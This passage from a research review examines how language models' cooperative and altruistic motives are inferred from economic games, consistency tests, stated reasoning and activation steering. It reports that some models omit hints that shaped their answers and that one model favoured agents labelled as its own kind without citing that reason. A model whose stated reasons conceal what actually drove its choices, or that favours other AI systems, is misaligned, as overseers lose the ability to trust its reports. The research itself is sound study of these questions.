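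Models are harder to compare because the formula has no separate term for precision, so a model that chooses more consistently has larger weights on everything. GPT-5.4's weight on its own payoff is more than twice Kimi's, but this doesn't show that GPT is greedier. Dividing each model's norm weight by its own-payoff weight removes the problem. Claude still ranks first by this ratio, while GPT falls from second to fourth, behind Grok and DeepSeek.

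### Which results hold up

Adl and Williams advise readers to rely on the signs of the weights and the ranking of the models more than on the exact values. To check the signs and rankings, they refitted the weights without any game in which a call to a model failed. Of the 40 signs, 35 stayed the same, and the models' rankings on the five weights were very similar (average rank correlation 0.967). The signs for own payoff, inequality and norms did not change for any model. The sign for reciprocity changed for DeepSeek, Grok and Kimi, and the sign for consistency changed for GLM and Kimi.

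This check does not remove any of the mock games, because the mock program never produced a failed call. The 3,080 remaining games include all 1,043 in Danish and Chinese, none of which Adl and Williams classify as real. Some of the agreement between the two sets of rankings may therefore come from the mock program. Refitting the weights on only the real games would be better.

If the results held up under that test, the norm weights would be the most useful of the five. Claude has the highest norm weight, both in absolute terms and relative to its own-payoff weight, while Kimi's and GLM's are negative. This means Kimi and GLM chose actions marked as norm violations more often than the other four features would predict, and Claude chose them less often.

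This is an informative and fairly robust description of how the models played this game. To treat it as a measure of how much each model cares about norms, researchers would also have to assume that they had marked the right actions as violations, that no omitted motive favours the same actions, and that the models understood the consequences of their choices. The comparison with the altruist suggests that researchers could test the first two assumptions by changing the gains from a violation without changing the norm, then checking whether the fitted weights still predict what each model does.

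## Testing an inferred motive: new games, stated reasons and internal changes

If a model really gives its partner's points a weight of 0.8, that weight should predict choices the researchers have not seen. A good fit within one game is weak evidence, because the researchers picked the weights to match those choices. Predicting other rounds of the same game is only a slightly harder test, since a fixed habit would probably carry over to them. A different game is a much better test, as long as nobody adjusts the weights after seeing the new choices.

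### One utility function for three games

Abels and colleagues ran this test on three open models: Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Each model played games of one to five rounds with a scripted partner. In every round both players received 10 tokens and chose a whole number from 0 to 10, which meant something different in each game:

- **Public goods game:** The number is the player's contribution.
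- **Collective-risk game:** The number is a contribution towards a target. If the players miss the target, they may lose part of what they kept.
- **Common-pool game:** The number is the effort a player puts into extracting a shared resource, which regrows but can collapse.

Choices also affected an environmental score that was not part of the monetary payoff. In some versions of the public goods game, contributing harmed the environment. In these versions, a player who cares about its partner should contribute, but one who cares about the environment should not.

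To avoid having to guess the model's beliefs, the researchers told it what rule its partner followed, such as always choosing 5 or copying the model's last choice. They assumed this utility function:

utility = material × [(1 − altruism) × own payoff + altruism × partner's payoff] − inequality × gap between payoffs + environment × environmental score

The material weight, the environment weight and the size of the inequality weight add up to 1. Altruism is the share of the material weight that goes to the partner's payoff, so a value of 0.5 means the player values both payoffs equally.

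Their Preference-Behavior Model estimates these weights together with five features of how the player decides: choice precision, how much it discounts later rounds, how often it looks only one round ahead, how strongly it tends to repeat its last move, and how often it picks at random. A low contribution can then count as short-sighted rather than selfish if the player's other choices support that.

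The researchers varied the payoffs, the number of rounds and the players' starting wealth across 500 scenarios per game. They tested each model with 24 personas that had different priorities, and without a persona as a control, for up to 315,000 games in total.

### Kind in preference tests, selfish in games

Abels and colleagues also gave the models 15 preference tests, ten of which are established in economics and psychology. In these tests, the model chooses from a list of ways to divide tokens, for example between itself and a passive recipient or an environmental cause.

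In the control condition, all three models had an altruism weight of about 0.5 in the preference tests but close to zero in every game. The environment weight was also lower in the games, while the inequality weight was near zero in both the tests and the games.

The difference in altruism is large enough to change behaviour. Suppose each token contributed to the public goods game returns 0.75 tokens to each player. The contributor loses 0.25 tokens and the partner gains 0.75, so contributing is worthwhile for anyone with an altruism of at least 0.25. Leaving the environment aside, a player with the altruism measured in the tests should contribute everything, and one with the altruism measured in the games should contribute nothing.

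The researchers checked this in the last round, where planning ahead cannot matter. In all three games, all three models earned more for themselves than the preference tests predicted. The gap was especially large for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game.

The experiment doesn't show why the models made more generous choices in the tests than in the games. One possible reason is that the tests list what each player gets from each option, whereas in the games the model has to work out its partner's payoff from the rules. The models may also have learned what a decent answer looks like from descriptions of the established tests in their training data. Either way, a generous choice in a dictator game is a poor guide to how these models play a social dilemma.

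### Recovering instructed priorities

The personas provide a partial check on the method because the researchers chose each persona's priorities and described them in words. They could then compare the estimated weights with the intended ones. Across all weights, the correlation was 0.92 in the collective-risk game, 0.89 in the public goods game, 0.87 in the common-pool game and 0.83 in the preference tests. The table shows average estimates for some of the targets. A negative inequality weight means that the persona likes gaps between payoffs.

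| Weight | Intended | Estimated from games | Estimated from preference tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism | 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Altruism | 1 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Inequality | 1 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Inequality | −0.5 | −0.27 | −0.34 |
| Material | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Material | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Material | 1 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Environment | 1 | 0.76 | 0.95 |

The method clearly distinguishes extreme priorities but is much less reliable for intermediate ones. In the games, it could hardly distinguish an intended material weight of one third from a weight of one half. The average for the environment also combines very different estimates, 0.99 in the collective-risk game and 0.42 in the common-pool game.

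An estimate that differs from the intended weights could mean that the method failed or that the model did not follow its persona exactly. To tell which, the researchers held back a quarter of the scenarios at a time and predicted the model's choices in them from the rest. The estimated weights predicted these choices better than the intended weights did, even when the researchers re-estimated planning and noise for the intended weights. Some of the differences therefore reflect real and consistent departures from the persona.

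### Does the preference carry over, or a habit?

The researchers then used the weights and decision features from one game to predict choices in another, without adjusting them. They compared these predictions with ones that assumed the model followed its persona's priorities perfectly. The transferred estimates were at least as accurate in most cases, including every transfer to the collective-risk game. They were slightly less accurate when Qwen's estimates were applied to the common-pool game and when Muse's estimates from the common-pool game were applied to the public goods game.

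The transferred estimates also gave the observed choices a higher probability than the perfect player did in every comparison. The perfect player is easy to beat on this measure, because it almost never makes a mistake and so gives almost no probability to any move but its best one, which means a single unexpected choice counts heavily against it. Results were more mixed for predictions of what each player would end up with, and every transfer from the common-pool game to the public goods game did worse than the perfect player.

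A language model that habitually chose low numbers would look selfish in the public goods game but restrained in the common-pool game, so weights estimated in one game would poorly predict its choices in the other. Other habits could transfer, because the researchers carried over the model's tendency to repeat moves and its rate of random choices along with the weights. They could separate the effect of the weights from that of these habits by transferring only the weights and estimating both of these again in the new game.

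A bigger difficulty is that the model had the same persona instructions in both games. The transfer results average over 23 personas and leave out the control condition, so they mostly show that a model interprets the same instructions in similar ways in different games. That is useful to a company that wants an agent to follow its priorities, but it is weak evidence about motives the model has without instructions. The best evidence about those motives comes from the control condition, where altruism was near zero in all three games.

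Abels and colleagues used only one wording for each persona and one description of each game, and they acknowledge that their method doesn't uniquely separate preferences from decision-making. Their utility function also has no term for norms, so a model that followed the rule "keep what you were given" could appear to have no altruism.

### Could any utility function fit?

Instead of assuming a utility function, researchers can ask whether any reasonable one could produce a model's choices. Economists call this a revealed-preference test.

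Suppose a player divides 100 points between itself and a partner. In the first task, each point is worth 2 tokens to the player or 1 token to the partner, and the player chooses 40 tokens for itself and 80 for the partner. In the second task, the values are reversed, and it chooses 80 tokens for itself and 40 for the partner. In each task, the player could have chosen its division from the other task and had 20 points left over. If more tokens for either player are better, no utility function can explain both choices.

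The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out contradictions of this kind, including ones that run through a chain of choices. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that choices from budgets like these satisfy GARP exactly when some well-behaved utility function could have produced them. Researchers also score players by how far their budgets would have to shrink to remove every contradiction. A perfectly consistent player scores 1, and the player in this example scores 0.8.

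In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 sets of 25 such tasks about risk, waiting, food and sharing with another person. In the sharing tasks, its choices contained no contradiction in 81 of 100 sets, and its average consistency score was 0.997, compared with 0.967 for people. Random choices would almost always have failed this test. GPT-3.5 also gave nearly equal weight to its own payoff and the other person's, whereas people favoured themselves.

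But the consistency depended on how the choices were presented. When the researchers wrote prices as "Y points = 1 unit" instead of "1 point = X units", the average score for sharing fell to 0.698, although the available choices were the same. When they asked the model to pick from 11 options, the score fell to 0.871. People also became less consistent after these changes, but by less.

Newer studies give equally mixed results. In *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, Seror (2025) tested 39 models on five moral questions, such as whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings. Each model answered 161 times, each time choosing from a different set of 100 possible combinations of answers. Seven models were more consistent than 95% of simulated random choosers. Chance alone would produce about two such models, so some of the seven probably had a stable pattern,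 but the other 32 models did not meet this threshold.

Buchanan and Foster found that twelve models ranked investments fairly consistently. They could also fine-tune an open model to have almost exactly the level of risk aversion they wanted. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly concludes that language models look rational in some narrow domains and fragile in others.

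Passing a consistency test doesn't reveal a player's motive. A player can pass by keeping everything, by always making the two payoffs equal, or by always spending 50 points on each person, whatever the points are worth. A player who splits the points evenly might care about both people, follow a norm of equal treatment or repeat a common phrase. Chen and colleagues suspect that the frequency of "50-50 split" in written text influenced GPT-3.5 when the wording was unfamiliar. In the original tasks, however, it spent more points on whoever gained more from them.

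Tests that use moral questions have the same problem. The models that passed Seror's test had ideal answers close to the middle of the scale, so a model that always chose the most neutral option could pass without any moral commitment. Seror accepts that the method cannot identify where the consistency comes from.

### Can a model explain its own choice?

A more direct approach is to read a model's written reasoning before it moves. In the public goods games of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, agents whose contributions declined over time appealed more to the Nash equilibrium than agents whose contributions grew, and cited free-riding 28 percentage points more often. The reasoning clearly correlates with the behaviour, but that doesn't show that it caused the behaviour.

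*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) separates three properties of written reasoning. It is sufficient if it determines the answer, complete if it includes everything in the prompt that affects the answer, and necessary if changing it would change the answer. For example, a model might cooperate because of the word "cooperate" in the prompt and then write a plausible argument about mutual benefit. The argument would be sufficient, since a reader could predict the move from it, but neither complete nor necessary.

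To test whether a model's stated reasons are complete, researchers often add a hint to a question and check whether the model mentions it. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such a hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Similarly, Claude Opus 4.8 shared resources more often with agents labelled as Claude models but rarely gave the label as a reason.

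Stated reasons can be true even when they omit something that influenced the model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the opposing view that a model may leave out an influence because it has limited room to write, which makes its reasoning incomplete but not misleading. But an incomplete account can be as unhelpful as a false one for identifying a motive if the missing part is the motive.

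Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. They took problems that Gemma 2 9B had solved correctly, put an error into one step of its reasoning and made it continue from there. The error led to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on school mathematics, 22.3% on general knowledge questions and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning problems. The model's answer depended more on what it had written when the task was harder for it.

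*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes evidence that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer, and that their reasoning tends to be more faithful when they need it to do well. If this also holds in games, researchers should trust written reasoning least in the simplest ones. A model can recall the answer to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma from its training and add the argument afterwards, but it is more likely to need the reasoning when working out how to treat an unfamiliar partner over 30 rounds.

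Reasoning affects play even in simple games, since GPT-4o contributed much less often when it had to write out its reasoning steps first. But the change could have come from any part of that reasoning, or from the request to reason at length.

Researchers can test a model's stated reason by changing the fact it relies on. *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models more self-consistent, describes this method. Suppose a model writes that it is cooperating because it will meet its partner again. The researchers then run the same game but tell the model that the two will never meet again. If the model still cooperates, the prospect of another meeting was not decisive. This test could also be applied to the reasons that Tewolde and colleagues and Kundu and colleagues collected, because sorting written reasons into categories cannot show whether they affected the choice.

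### When the right answer is known

Nobody knows a model's real motive for cooperating, which makes its explanations hard to check. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, avoided this problem by giving models randomly chosen preferences. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on the choices of 100 characters. Macbeth, for instance, was buying a flat and might care a lot about ceiling height and dislike natural light. The training data included the characters' choices but not the weight they gave to each feature.

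Both models learned to choose as the characters would. The researchers then asked them, in separate conversations, how much weight they gave each feature. The correlation between the reported weights and those the models actually used was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. The original models could not guess the weights, so common sense does not explain the result. Training the models on examples of correct reports raised the correlations to about 0.75 for characters not in those examples.

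This is good evidence that a model's description of its preferences can be informative. But a correlation of 0.54 accounts for less than a third of the variation in the weights, and the models were describing what they would do when playing a character. The test also had no socially preferred answer. Questions about selfishness usually do, and developers train models to give answers that people approve of.

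*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) uses a similar design and finds that researchers can measure, without looking at a model's report, whether the report is grounded in the model's learned preferences. If this works outside the narrow training used in the experiment, researchers could check a model's claim to be fair even when they don't already know whether the claim is true.

### Stated values and actual choices

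Several studies, including *Alignment Revisited* (2025), compare a model's stated preferences, which are the values it endorses in general, with its revealed preferences, which are the choices it makes in particular situations. A model might rank honesty above profit when asked in general terms, then choose profit over honesty when it plays the role of a company.

The size of this gap depends heavily on how researchers ask. *Mind the Gap* (2026) finds that stated and revealed preferences agree much better when a model can decline to rank two values in the general questions, which filters out weak preferences. When models can also stay neutral in the concrete situations, many almost always do, and agreement falls to around zero or below. Some reported inconsistency therefore comes from forcing models to choose when their preferences are weak.

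That problem can't explain why Abels and colleagues found altruism in the preference tests but not in the games, because the models had to make choices in both. For the same reason, replacing questions about values with small decisions does not remove the gap.

### Changing the model from the inside

Researchers can also change a model's internal activations and see whether its choices change, as Cook and colleagues did with their control vectors in the dictator game. A successful intervention shows that the change can cause the behaviour, which a correlation alone can't show. It doesn't show that the model normally produces the behaviour in the same way, or what the changed activations represent.

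Lekeas and Stamatopoulos looked for the source of cooperation in Llama 3 8B, which processes text in 32 steps called layers. They estimated what the model would answer if it stopped after each layer. In a prisoner's dilemma, it leaned towards defection through about the first three quarters of the layers. The probability of cooperation then rose to 95% before falling to 39% in the last layer. The late rise also appeared in the base model, before instruction training.

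The researchers also found a direction in the activations (a fixed pattern of changes) that controlled whether the model cooperated. By adjusting its strength at a single layer, they could move the probability of cooperation smoothly from 0% to 92.5%.

Other results make it unlikely that this direction represents the model's motive to cooperate. When the researchers replaced "Cooperate" and "Defect" with neutral labels, the late rise disappeared. They also tested the direction in a stag hunt, where two players do best if both hunt a stag but each can safely catch a hare alone. Strengthening the direction made the model choose the hare, the less cooperative option, more often. When they repeated the search with new prompts, they found a different direction that had almost no effect in the same test.

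Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also write that three models rank in the same order by their last-layer probability of cooperation as by how often they cooperate after reasoning. Their results contradict this, since Llama 3 70B had the highest probability, 82%, but defected almost every time after reasoning step by step.

*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) reports that steering a model along an internal direction associated with altruism raised its average gift in the dictator game from $15 to $55, more than half of what it had. Steering it the opposite way did not reliably make it selfish, and strong steering in that direction increased its offers. Altruism and selfishness may therefore not be two ends of one scale inside the model. If so, a single altruism weight, which can only go up or down, would describe the model's choices but not how it makes them.

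In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B gave away 49% of its money when the prompt described it as a "generous" decision-maker and 22% when the prompt described it as "selfish". They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into features that are easier to interpret, and selected 2,048 features that differed between the two prompts.

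They then kept the "generous" prompt but set some features to their values under the "selfish" one. Changing 328 features that are relatively active in multi-step reasoning tasks lowered giving by 10 percentage points. Changing a similar number of features more active in quick judgements lowered it by only 1 point, and changing a random set of the remaining features had even less effect.

The researchers also combined the features into one direction and added it under a neutral prompt. In the trust game, this raised the share of money the model invested from 16% to 43%, while subtracting the direction lowered it to 3%. Contributions to a public good and offers in the ultimatum game also changed as expected. Answers to three number puzzles hardly changed, so the direction did not simply make the model give larger numbers.

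The direction's effect carries over to other games, which is an important success but does not establish that the motive is concern for others. Zhang and colleagues built the direction from the difference between two personas, so adding it may work much like telling the model to be generous. That instruction would also affect all of these games but not the puzzles.

One of their variations hints at what the direction does. They changed the dictator game so that the recipient received either a quarter of each dollar given or four times as much, and adding the direction increased giving in both versions. An altruist should give at the higher rate if it values the recipient's money at least a quarter as much as its own, but at the lower rate only if it values that money at least four times as much as its own. Strong inequality aversion is a more plausible explanation, because giving away a dollar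 at the lower rate still narrows the gap by $1.25. A rule that generous people give, whatever the recipient gains, would also explain the result.
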